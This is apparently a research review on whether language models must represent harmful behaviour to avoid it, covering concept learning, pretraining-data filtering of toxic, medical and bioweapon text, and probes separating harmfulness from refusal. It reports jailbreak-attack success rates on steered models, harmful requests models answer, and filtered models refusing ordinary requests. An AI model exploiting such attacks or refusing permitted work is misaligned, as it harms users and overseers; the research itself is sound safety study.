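The joint method had similar help, because the researchers had programmed it to consider that a walker might overlook notches. They acknowledge that real situations have countless features a person could overlook. An observer who had never considered that possibility could not have inferred it from the trajectories. This gives some support to the representation reading, since an observer must be able to represent a distinction before it can notice that someone else has missed it. But the paper's title claims more than this result supports, because the joint method works out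 concepts and values together from the same behaviour, without needing either one first.

### What "concept" means in the model

The paper's "concepts" are beliefs about how the world works. Alice's construal can differ from the truth only in its dynamics, T̃, which specify what happens after each action. This does not cover categories such as "harmful". Suppose two raters agree that a joke will embarrass a colleague for an hour and have no other effect, but disagree about whether that counts as harm. Their dynamics are identical, so the mismatch is 0 and the bound implies that ignoring construals causes no loss. The model can represent their disagreement only as a difference in what they value.

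The paper's practical examples are like the Alice example. People who don't know they are eligible for financial support will not apply for it, and a government should not infer that they don't want it. A surgeon who leaves an instrument inside a patient did not intend to. These are good reasons for an AI system to consider what people know before it infers what they want, but they don't show that it needs a concept of harm before it can learn that harm is bad.

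In the companion paper, *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues use "concept" more broadly, to include the meanings of words. They draw on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit sits in the grass. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "temporal stage of a rabbit", and pointing at more rabbits would not settle which. Rane and colleagues suspect that human feedback on a model's replies has a similar weakness, because it acts on behaviour and nobody knows exactly how it affects the model's concepts.

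That paper also describes the psychologist Susan Carey's theory that a child first learns a word as a placeholder, before she has the concept, and gradually fills it with meaning, mainly by analogy. If this is right, a child could know that "cheating" is bad before she has much idea what it is.

### How many categories fit the examples

Learning a category from labelled cases is closer to what developers do when they teach a model to avoid something. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, criticised Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to teach values this way. Hibbard suggested first building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result as the values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that a machine with these values might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard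 replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do, and that molecular pictures would certainly not fool it.

Yudkowsky answers that being able to tell two things apart is different from knowing how to classify them. Suppose the training examples are three smiles, marked positive, and eight pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, marked negative. A category that includes molecular smiley faces fits all eleven labels, and so does one that excludes them. A very intelligent machine would easily see that a molecule is not a face, but the labels don't determine whether the molecule counts as positive.

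A very large number of categories can fit the same set of examples. If objects have three yes-or-no features, there are 2³ = 8 kinds of object and 2⁸ = 256 ways of dividing them into positive and negative. After a learner has seen labels for four of the kinds, 16 of these categories still fit. Any kind she has not seen is positive in eight of the 16 and negative in the other eight, so the examples give her no information about it. With forty features, as Yudkowsky calculates in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, there are more than a trillion kinds of object, and the number of categories is 2 raised to the power of that number. A learner who treated all categories alike would have to see a label for every kind of object to identify the right category.

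A learner can therefore generalise only if it favours some categories from the start. Researchers call this preference an inductive bias, and Wittgenstein's pupil had an unusual one. Yudkowsky asks whether the bias of Hibbard's machine would match ours, which more intelligence does not guarantee.

A classifier can pass a test on new examples without having learned the intended concept. Yudkowsky retells a story, which he warns may not be true, about researchers who trained a network to detect camouflaged tanks. They trained it on half of their 200 photographs and it classified the other half perfectly, but it did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. In both halves, the photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather and still passed the researchers' test.

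He also argues that labels cannot convey considerations that never affected the people who gave them. Someone sorting pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece would never have met a patient whose brain is largely destroyed but whom machines keep alive, so the labels contain no information about what the sorter would have thought of switching off the machines. Hart would have called this an open case. It is as hard for the teacher as for the learner, because the teacher has not decided what she wants the category to include.

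The counting argument proves that a learner without a bias will fail, but not that any particular learner has the wrong bias. Yudkowsky was also too pessimistic about one of his own examples. He ridiculed the idea of teaching a network to play chess by showing it winning and losing sequences of moves, but networks have since learned to play from records of games. A language model also learns from text in which people discuss what smiles mean to them, and a collection of labelled faces doesn't contain that evidence.

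A machine with exactly the right concept of a smile could still do terrible things. Yudkowsky imagines such a machine wiring people's faces into permanent smiles. The fault would lie in the developers' decision to make it value smiling.

### Learning from acceptable cases only

Hibbard's machine had the advantage of negative examples. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that some sets of possibilities cannot be learned from positive examples alone. His proof concerned languages, where the positive examples are grammatical sentences, but the argument applies to any rule that sorts cases into two groups.

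Imagine a library that accepts books up to a certain number of days late. The limit could be one day, two days or any other number, or there could be no limit. A newcomer sees only the returns that the librarians accept. Sooner or later she sees every delay that they accept, in any order and with any number of repeats. After each return she guesses the policy, and she succeeds if from some point on she always guesses correctly. Gold's argument shows that no method of guessing succeeds for every policy:

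1. Take any method that works whenever there is a limit. Show the newcomer only books that are one day late. The limit might be one day, so she must eventually guess "one day".
2. Now add books that are two days late. By the same reasoning, she must eventually change her guess to "two days".
3. Continue with three days, four days and so on, without end.
4. She has now seen every possible delay, which is what she would see in a library with no limit. But she has kept changing her guess and has never settled on "no limit".

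So a method that works for every limit fails when there is no limit. If the newcomer also saw refusals, and eventually saw every delay either accepted or refused, she could solve the problem by guessing "no limit" until the first refusal, and after that guessing one day less than the shortest delay she had seen refused.

*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) corrects several common misreadings of the theorem. The theorem applies even to rules as simple as the library's policies, because it depends on how the possible rules are related: each one contains the one before, and a final one contains them all. It also applies to every learner, however clever. Treating the absence of long delays as evidence of a limit is a sensible strategy, but some policy and some sequence of returns will still defeat it. Without the "no limit" policy, the newcomer could succeed by always guessing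 the longest delay she had seen. Success therefore depends on which possibilities the learner considers, as it does with Yudkowsky's categories.

A language model that learned to behave only from demonstrations of good replies would be in the newcomer's position. Comparisons between a better and a worse reply provide some of the negative evidence that demonstrations lack. Descriptions also have an advantage over positive examples, since a notice saying "no more than thirty days late" would immediately make the library's policy clear to anyone who could read it.

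Johnson doubts that Gold's theorem has much to do with how children learn to speak, and his reasons also apply to learning norms. Gold required success for every possible sequence of examples, however strange, and set no deadline. A child only has to learn in normal surroundings, and her language can differ slightly from her parents', but she has to learn it within a few years. Johnson compares the theorem to Kurt Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, which isn't a problem for people who use calculators. Gold's result refutes the claim that positive examples are always enough, but it doesn't show that they fail in ordinary cases.

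### Why a narrow rule can be the better guess

A Bayesian learner looks for the most probable rule given the examples, without requiring certainty. If the examples are a random sample, positive examples can make a rule less probable even when they are consistent with it. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates this with a friend who picks one of several dice, with between six and ten sides, and rolls it twelve times, getting a number below six each time. Any of the dice could have produced these results, but a ten-sided die would probably have shown a higher number. The results are (10/6)¹², or about 460, times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one. This illustrates the size principle, under which each further example strengthens the case for the smallest possibility that fits the evidence.

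The same reasoning applies to prohibitions. Suppose a new employee knows of four kinds of deception: hiding a fault, inflating a figure, inventing a reference and backdating a letter. Each could be directed at clients, suppliers, colleagues or managers, which makes 16 acts. The firm might forbid only the four acts that deceive clients, or it might forbid all 16. She sees three reprimands, all for deceiving clients.

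The probability that a randomly chosen violation would be the one she saw is 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/16 under the wide rule. For three violations, the probabilities are (1/4)³ = 1/64 and (1/16)³ = 1/4,096, so the evidence favours the narrow rule by 64 to 1. If she had thought the two rules equally likely, she should now be about 98.5% confident in the narrow one, even though nobody has told her that deceiving a supplier is acceptable.

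The result depends most on the assumption that the reprimands are a random sample of everything the rule forbids. If the manager checks only letters to clients, both rules predict the same reprimands and the ratio falls to 1 to 1. Similarly, when raters label replies that someone else has chosen, the choice of replies doesn't depend on the rule, so three "undesirable" labels on replies that both rules forbid would favour neither rule. The developer would learn more from a label on a reply that deceives a supplier, because only one of the rules forbids it.

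The employee's starting beliefs also matter. If she had thought the wide rule 100 times as likely as the narrow one, perhaps because most firms have it, she should still favour it by 100 to 64 after the reprimands. Her conclusion also depends on which rules she considers. If the three reprimands were for different acts, a rule forbidding only those three would fit even better than the narrow rule, by (4/3)³ or about 2.4 to 1. She avoids this absurd conclusion only because she considers such a rule very unlikely or never thinks of it. The calculation also assumes that the manager makes no mistakes. A single unwarranted reprimand for deceiving a supplier would eliminate the narrow rule.

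### Whether people learn moral rules this way

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues proposed that the size principle helps explain some distinctions in ordinary morality. A child who hears that she must not break promises could take this to cover only her own promises, or to mean that she should minimise broken promises by anyone. Her own broken promises are a subset of all broken promises, so if adults scold her only for things she did, and never for failing to stop someone else, the narrower interpretation becomes more probable. The inference is weaker if parents pay more attention to what their own child does.

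Children seem to need a way like this to fill in the details. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of conversations suggesting that parents rarely explain moral rules to young children, and usually instruct them with something like "no!" or "don't!". If so, children learn detailed norms mostly from labels and very little from definitions, which counts against the definition reading.

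Partington and colleagues tested the size principle on 480 adults. Participants saw an island shared by two invented peoples, with about 35% of each group wearing a ribbon. They then saw four ribbon-wearers from one group, each marked as breaking a rule, and had to work out whether the rule applied only to that group. When the group made up 20% of the population, participants applied the rule to that group only in 54% of the responses that the researchers could classify, compared with 43% when it made up 80%.

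The difference is in the direction that the size principle predicts, but it is much smaller than predicted. On an island of 100 inhabitants, seven of the 35 ribbon-wearers would belong to the smaller group. If the four violations are treated as independent draws, they favour the narrow rule by (35/7)⁴ = 625 to 1 when the smaller group broke the rule, and by (35/28)⁴, or about 2.4 to 1, when the larger group did. Someone who began with no preference between the rules should therefore almost always have chosen the narrow one when the smaller group broke the rule. People also chose inclusive rules more often than an unbiased Bayesian learner would. In a similar study of 120 children, those aged seven and eight took account of the size of the group, while those aged five and six tended to apply the rule to everyone regardless.

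Other research also suggests that people's prior expectations matter. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, discuss the finding that people needed only a single violation to infer that a rule forbade causing an outcome but not allowing it. With one example, the size principle would favour the narrow rule only weakly, by 4 to 1 in the case of the deceptive employees. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have already learned that most rules are about what one does, and expect a new rule to be the same. The bias that a learner needs may therefore come partly from rules it learned earlier.

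Learners also have to decide about acts that nobody has mentioned. Nichols and Gaus, in *Unspoken Rules*, describe two assumptions they might make, either that whatever is not forbidden is permitted or that whatever is not permitted is forbidden. They predicted which one people would adopt by supposing that teachers choose examples to be helpful. A helpful teacher who lists three things pupils may not do probably means that the rest is permitted, whereas one who lists three things they may do probably means that the rest is forbidden. A set of labelled cases can thus convey different norms depending on what the learner believes about the person who chose them.

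May objects that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as failing to pay a debt, answer an email or remember a birthday, so Nichols's theory has to explain how people learn wide rules as readily as narrow ones. Nichols can reply that people receive different evidence about the two kinds of rule.

The other difficulty is that the learner's evidence in the theory is mainly what parents or society treat as a violation, and they may be wrong. May's example is how American attitudes towards gay people changed over a few decades, across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations. He thinks an important cause was that people loved and respected relatives and friends who had come out, and could not reconcile this with condemning other gay people. They decided that some of the verdicts they grew up with were mistaken.

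## Experiments that remove harmful material from training data

The learners in the previous section had all encountered some violations or descriptions of them. Researchers can train a language model that has encountered very few by removing text of a particular kind from its pretraining data. If a model must represent a behaviour before it can avoid or refuse it, a model trained on the remaining text should be bad at both. The results are mixed. Models that have read less abusive text are worse at recognising abuse, but a model that has read almost no medical text can learn to refuse medical questions more reliably than one that has read a lot of it.

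### Filtering out toxic text

For years, developers filtered abusive text out of training data but seldom reported the effect. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured it in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, a study of 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) each. They scored every document with the Perspective API, a public service that rates text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely to be toxic). For each of five thresholds between 0.3 and 0.95, they removed the documents that scored above it and trained a model on the rest.

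The filtered models wrote less toxic text but were also worse at identifying it. The researchers tested identification on three collections of labelled text, covering social bias, hate speech and hostile statements about particular groups. The filtered models did worse even after further training on labelled examples from the collection being tested. This supports the weaker form of the representation reading, that recognition is worse without exposure.

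However, the filter may also have removed well-written text. In the collections that Longpre and colleagues studied, highly toxic documents had better text quality on average than less toxic ones, according to a separate classifier, and books were the most toxic source. Filtering also made the models worse at answering questions on most subjects. Some of the loss in recognising toxicity could have come from having less high-quality text in the training data.

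Rathi and Radford trace the worry about refusal to J. Wu, whose blog post *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021) discusses how to train an anti-racist model. Wu pointed out that if a user asked a model trained on filtered text for an essay defending a racist thesis, how well the model wrote it would depend on how far it could generalise from other essays and from statements similar to the thesis. Wu preferred to leave racist text in the pretraining data, from which the model would acquire knowledge, and then teach the model to argue against such a thesis. He compared this, in what he called a very imperfect analogy, to raising a child, who should learn about racism and then how to combat it, rather than grow up sheltered from it.

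The post reports no experiment, and it doesn't claim that a sheltered model would be unable to refuse. Wu mainly worried that the model would work out how to write the essay anyway, and he expected filtering to become less effective as models got better at generalising. Two later findings support him. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators still produced unsafe pictures after training on a collection in which a classifier had found no unsafe ones, apparently by combining elements of safe pictures. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that filtering and rewriting the training text did not stop a language model from behaving unsafely by generalising from safe text. These findings weaken the case for filtering. They also weaken the case for the representation reading's reliance on exposure, because a model that can assemble a behaviour from harmless parts may also be able to recognise one it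 has never seen.

### Adding toxic text to clean text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided losing prose by keeping the clean text constant and adding toxic text to it. They expected the added text to give the model a clearer representation of toxicity, which developers could then use to suppress toxic output.

Their reasoning starts from the idea that a network represents a feature of text, such as toxicity, as a direction in its internal activity. A network with more features than dimensions cannot keep all these directions at right angles, so some of them overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

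Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are arrows of length 1 along the two features' directions, and their product is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a network has to fit three features into a plane. If it spaces their lines evenly, 60 degrees apart, each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines are only 20 degrees apart, those two features have an entanglement of 0.94.

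Entanglement matters for steering, in which a developer changes a model's internal activity along a chosen direction while the model generates text. If the two close features are toxicity and informality, pushing the activity one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.94 units away from informality, so the model becomes stiff as well as polite.

The researchers tested the idea on a toy network that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. At least one feature in such a network must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more. The features came from three artificial sources of text, and the researchers varied how much text one source supplied. When that source supplied very little, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, the entanglement of its features fell towards the others' average of about 0.8.

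For the main experiment, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They used the same amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, for every version. They then added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few content rules, in proportions from 0 to 25% in steps of 5%. They trained each version twice.

They then fitted probes to the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. The probes classified statements as toxic or harmless, using a set of 8,960 that people had labelled. Their average accuracy was higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model, which had none. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points. The average gain was small, but more heads reached high accuracy, and steering uses only the most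 accurate ones. Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, about six were toxic in the clean model and about 11 in the other. The clean model evidently still represented toxicity, though slightly less well.

The researchers then tested whether the better representation made toxicity easier to suppress. They had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two standard collections, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and rated the continuations with the Perspective API on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column of the table gives the model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises as its predictions get worse.

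| 4chan text added | Intervention | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| None | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| None | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| None | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Prompt asking for respectful text | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
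| 10% | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without any intervention, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With a prompt or steering, it was less toxic. The contrast was most striking under strong steering, at 2.6 against 19.8 on ToxiGen, but strong steering also harmed the 4chan model's predictions more than the clean model's. A fairer comparison uses medium steering for the 4chan model and strong steering for the clean one, which gives them about the same loss. The 4chan model was then much less toxic on ToxiGen, at 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts, at 14.3 against 13.3. With weak steering, which harmed neither model's predictions much, the 4chan model was less toxic on both benchmarks.

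Under steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%. It increased at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's. Training on comparisons between better and worse replies showed a similar pattern, with ToxiGen scores of 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the 10% model. After training on demonstrations, the gap was much smaller, with scores of 39.3 and 37.6. The researchers also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% of the time on the 10% model, a difference of 15 prompts that could be due to chance.

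These were small models trained on at most 26 billion tokens, and Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the best proportion for their own models by experiment. The toxicity results also depend on a single automatic measure, the Perspective API, which Longpre and colleagues note wrongly marks some neutral text as toxic. A steered model could get a low toxicity score by avoiding words that the API penalises while remaining just as hostile.

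The experiment also does not show which property of 4chan helped. Compared with web pages, its posts are shorter, slangier and more argumentative as well as more abusive. The study did not include a model trained on the same amount of civil forum conversation instead, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the abuse. Even taken at face value, the results support only the weaker sense of the representation reading, because prompting and steering both reduced toxicity on ToxiGen in a model trained on very little toxic text.

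### Removing medicine

Rathi and Radford tried to filter out a subject rather than a behaviour. They wanted to know whether filtering could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but even their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was too small to show dangerous abilities. They therefore used medicine as a harmless substitute and tried to remove it while keeping related subjects such as biology.

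The experiments compared three ways of filtering medical content out of training. Document filtering deletes every document that a classifier marks as medical. Token removal keeps the document but replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so a sentence about inserting a catheter loses only its medical words. Loss masking lets the model read the medical tokens but never trains it to predict them.

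Token removal was by far the most thorough method. A developer using unfiltered text could train a model that predicted medical writing as well as the largest token-removal model with about a 7,000th of the computing power, compared with about a 30th for document filtering. All the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical examinations. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the loss-masking model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

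The researchers then trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions. The training examples paired common health questions with one-sentence refusals, and ordinary requests with normal answers. A model that generalised as intended would refuse new health questions and answer everything else.

| Pretraining text | Refusals of new health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
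|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | The baseline | The baseline |
| Token removal | Twice the baseline | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the baseline | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more often than ordinary requests | Almost as often as health questions |

The model with the least medical knowledge was the best at refusing to discuss medicine. This is strong evidence that a model does not need detailed knowledge of a subject to refuse questions about it.

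The poor result for document filtering is less certain. In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence. The document-filtered model then rarely refused ordinary requests and was only slightly worse than the baseline on health questions. In the main experiment, it may have struggled more with learning when to write a refusal than with recognising medicine.

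Rathi and Radford say token removal succeeded because it made refusal easy to learn. The model had received almost no training on medical tokens, so it could learn to refuse whenever a question contained unfamiliar ones. This doesn't work for toxicity, because abusive remarks consist largely of common words. For example, "Go back where you came from" could be advice to a lost hiker or abuse shouted at an immigrant. A model trained on filtered text has still been trained on those words, so it has to judge how someone is using them.

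The other two filters fit this explanation reasonably well. Loss masking leaves medical words in the model's training input, so they are less unfamiliar, and the loss-masking model refused about as often as the baseline. Document filtering leaves in most of the medical words scattered through documents that are mainly about other subjects. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and the classifier marked 18% as medical, so at least 59% contained some medical tokens and stayed in the training data. A model trained on them may see enough medical text for the subject to be familiar, but too little to learn it well.

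The researchers also tested the explanation with probes. If a model represents medicine only as unfamiliar text, it should distinguish poorly between areas of medicine. They fitted probes to separate documents on neurology from documents on infectious disease. The probes did much worse on token-filtered models than on the baseline and the document-filtered model, although they were about equally good on all the models at separating either specialty from non-medical text.

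This is what the explanation predicts, but the researchers ran the test only on models with 61 million parameters. In their separate test of telling medical from non-medical tokens, small token-filtered models also did worse than the baseline, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The gap between specialties might narrow too. A more direct test would be to also remove a harmless subject, such as chess, from the training data, train the model to refuse medical questions, and then ask it about chess. If unfamiliarity triggers the refusals, the model should refuse to discuss chess as well. Rathi and Radford draw a similar conclusion, that filtering doesn't allow fine control over several removed subjects.

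### Refusing a subject and judging an act

A developer who wants a model to stay away from medicine can treat every medical question alike, but most norms about behaviour require finer distinctions. To prevent flattery, a developer could delete every compliment from the training text. The resulting model might learn to refuse whenever a user asks for praise, as the token-removal model did with medicine. But the developer wants it to praise good poems and not bad ones. A model that has read hardly any praise would probably be as poor at telling earned from unearned compliments as the filtered models were at telling neurology from infectious disease.

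Deleting only the false compliments would not give her what she wants either. The model would still see "masterful" in reviews of good books, so nothing in a false compliment would be unfamiliar to it. To recognise one, it would have to compare the compliment with the work, and she would have removed the examples where the two don't match.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between propensities and knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered out text about biology relevant to weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models still largely lacked this knowledge after as many as 10,000 steps of further training on such text, though they could use the information when a prompt supplied it. Earlier attempts to filter toxic text had sometimes left models easier to manipulate. To explain the difference, the researchers speculate that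 a model may need exposure to a harmful propensity, such as being abusive or trying to comply with harmful requests, in order to resist it. They suggest that exposure is unnecessary when the aim is to suppress precise knowledge, which a model can only get from a small number of documents.

O'Brien and colleagues' account separates medicine from toxicity, as Rathi and Radford's does, but the two accounts disagree about some cases. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist might ask the same question about growing a virus. The answer is knowledge, so O'Brien and colleagues would expect filtering to suppress it. But deciding which person to help is a judgement about an act, and a model unfamiliar with the whole subject has no basis for making that judgement, so it can only refuse both people or fail to help either of them.

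*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which filtered text about AI, raises a similar concern that the resulting model probably does not know why deceptive acts by AI systems are harmful. Recognising harm would not be enough to prevent harmful responses. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) observes that a model can retain information about harmfulness and still produce a harmful response.

The distinction between subjects and acts is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from comparing studies that used different models, texts and tests. Li and colleagues did not remove a subject, and Rathi and Radford did not remove a behaviour. A proper test would remove a subject from one copy of a training text and a behaviour from another, then train the resulting models to refuse in the same way.

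### What each filter counts as harmful

A filter has to classify every piece of text, so its developers need a way to identify what it should remove. In the medical experiment, the developers started with a written definition based mainly on the topics of the examinations they planned to use as tests. The definition included symptoms, treatments, immunology and neurology, but excluded psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and childcare. Under this definition, an explanation of how a vaccine produces immunity is medical, but a report on how many children a vaccination campaign reached is not.

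To turn that definition into labels, Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, and had one AI model describe each feature in words. Another model read the descriptions and judged which were medical, using written criteria and examples. Tokens that strongly activated at least two of the 600 medical features were labelled "medical", as were certain neighbouring tokens. A small classifier then learned from these labels to sort the rest of the training text. When the researchers deliberately added errors to the classifier's output, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. However, classifiers that learned from coarser labels, on whole sentences or documents, were only slightly worse filters than those that learned from labelled tokens.

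O'Brien and colleagues began with examples, the 24,453 documents that accompany WMDP-Bio, an existing test of knowledge related to biological weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from these documents. Their strictest filter removed every pretraining document containing at least two of those terms, about 8% of the total. They say they did not try to settle which biology knowledge is acceptable, and used performance on WMDP-Bio as their target.

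*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study at Anthropic by Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), compared written criteria with examples more directly. It tested six methods of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one, a large model flagged violations using a written description of what counts as harmful. In another, a much smaller model was trained on labelled examples. The large model did slightly better on artificial test documents, scoring 0.96 against 0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

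The ranking changed when the researchers filtered real training data. The small model worked well alone, but a filter that combined it with the large model's verdicts slightly increased knowledge of weapons. Chen and colleagues suggest that harm may be too subtle to specify in a prompt and easier to learn from labelled examples. They also mention that real documents differ from the artificial ones, which could explain the result even if examples have no general advantage. They never tested the large model as a filter by itself because it was too expensive to run on all the training data.

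The filter they chose lowered the model's accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the model's 8.7 percentage points above guessing, or about a third.

These filters support the definition reading only if "definition" is broad enough to include a set of examples. A classifier can learn from labelled documents what to remove without anyone writing a rule, but someone must still choose the documents. Chen and colleagues had a model answer questions from WMDP to make their harmful test documents, and ordinary science questions to make their harmless ones. Whoever wrote those questions had already largely decided what counts as harmful.

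The meaning of "toxic" in the earlier experiments also depends on other people's decisions. Longpre and colleagues call any document toxic if their classifier flags it, whether or not a human reader would agree. The Perspective API was trained on online comments that annotators had marked for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. Its documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the developer's goals, so two developers may classify a document with a score of 0.6 differently. Li and colleagues classified training data by its source, and treated 4chan as almost completely toxic.

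Different classifiers can disagree about the same sentence. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of such classifiers, includes an advertisement for cannabis sweets that human annotators marked as an invitation to substance abuse. The pretraining filters let it through, but two models that developers use to screen conversations labelled it unsafe and a third labelled it controversial. Better classifiers would not remove all such disagreements, because whether data is harmful depends on context, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. Developers may find it easiest to filter material they can recognise without much context. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists sexual content and personal information among the things the model's developers removed, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

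A claim that a model has seen no examples of a behaviour means only that a particular classifier found none in its training data, as *No Safe Dose* acknowledges about its own "0%" collection. Filtering can keep a model ignorant of a subject, but only if another model or a person already knows enough to recognise it. Rathi and Radford labelled their data with models far more capable than the ones they were training, and they expect labellers with such an advantage to become harder to find as models grow.

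Wu noticed that a developer can partly avoid the problem of definition by removing everything doubtful. Rathi and Radford found that this works for medicine. Even a poor classifier can filter effectively if its threshold for removing text is low, provided the developer can afford to train a large enough model on what remains and accepts some loss of ability in other subjects. Filtering flattery this way would do more harm, because removing every doubtful compliment would also remove many sincere ones, and with them much of the evidence about when praise is deserved.

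## Evidence from inside models on recognising harm and refusing

A refusal alone doesn't show why a model refused. The medical models in the previous section, for example, may have refused questions simply because the words were unfamiliar. To find out whether a model has recognised a request as harmful, researchers have to examine its internal activity. In the models studied so far, recognising harm and refusing look more like two processes that usually occur together than a single process, so a refusal may not mean that the model recognised harm.

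### Telling harm and refusal apart

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so ordinary cases cannot separate recognising harm from refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They used three open chat models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2, with seven or eight billion parameters each.

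They recorded each model's internal activity at two points, the last token of the user's request and the last of the formatting markers that follow it, just before the reply. At each point they averaged the activity for refused harmful requests and for accepted harmless ones. They then scored the exceptions by which average they were closer to:

s = cos(h, average for refused harmful) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless)

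Here h is the activity for one request, and a positive score means that the request looks more like the refused harmful ones.

| Request | At the end of the request, mostly resembles | At the end of the markers, mostly resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

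At the first point the models sorted requests by harm, and at the second by whether they were about to refuse. If a single process both recognised harm and decided whether to refuse, each kind of exception should have fallen on the same side at both points.

Subtracting one average from the other at the first point gives a harmfulness direction, and doing the same at the second point gives a refusal direction. On Llama 2, the cosine between these directions was only about 0.1. For comparison, the activity for new requests that the model refused had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction.

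Steering harmless requests along either direction could make the models refuse them. On Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models. Since both directions can produce refusals, this experiment could not show that they do different things.

Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also a word typical of refusals. Steering Qwen 2 towards harmfulness changed its answer to "Certainly", while steering it towards refusal generally left the answer at "No". The other models gave similar results. Greater agreeableness is unlikely to explain the switch to "Certainly", because the same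 harmfulness direction had made models refuse when the question was absent.

*HARC* (2026) also finds that the two directions diverge in some layers, most strongly in the late layers of Llama 3.1, and reports the same structure in five model families.

### When recognition and refusal disagree

Zhao and colleagues also used the score at the end of the request, averaged over all layers, to classify the exceptions.

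| Model | Answered harmful requests scored as harmful | Refused harmless requests scored as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 93.9% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2 | 54.6% | 91.6% |

The right-hand column is good evidence that models refuse requests they do not represent as harmful. The evidence that they recognise harm and comply anyway is strong only for Llama 2. Of the harmful requests that Llama 3 and Qwen 2 answered, more than 40% scored as harmless, so the models may have answered many of them because they did not recognise the harm. Those scores have two other possible explanations. The researchers put the boundary between harmful and harmless at zero and acknowledge that the best boundary may lie elsewhere. The harmful labels also came from a benchmark, and a model might have learned a narrower idea of harm than the benchmark uses.

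In another test, further training made a model more likely to answer harmful requests, but its internal score for harm hardly changed. A developer who looked only at its replies might have concluded that it could no longer recognise harm.

The researchers also found that the harmfulness direction varied with the kind of risk, while the refusal directions for different risks were similar. So a model may represent harm in several ways that lead to much the same response.

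*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested what information the open model OLMo-3 uses when it refuses. The experiment swapped parts of the model's representation of moral content between matched requests, using 42 pairs. Swapping larger parts had a growing effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusals levelled off at about what a single harm direction produced. About three-quarters of what determined the refusals lay outside the moral representation.

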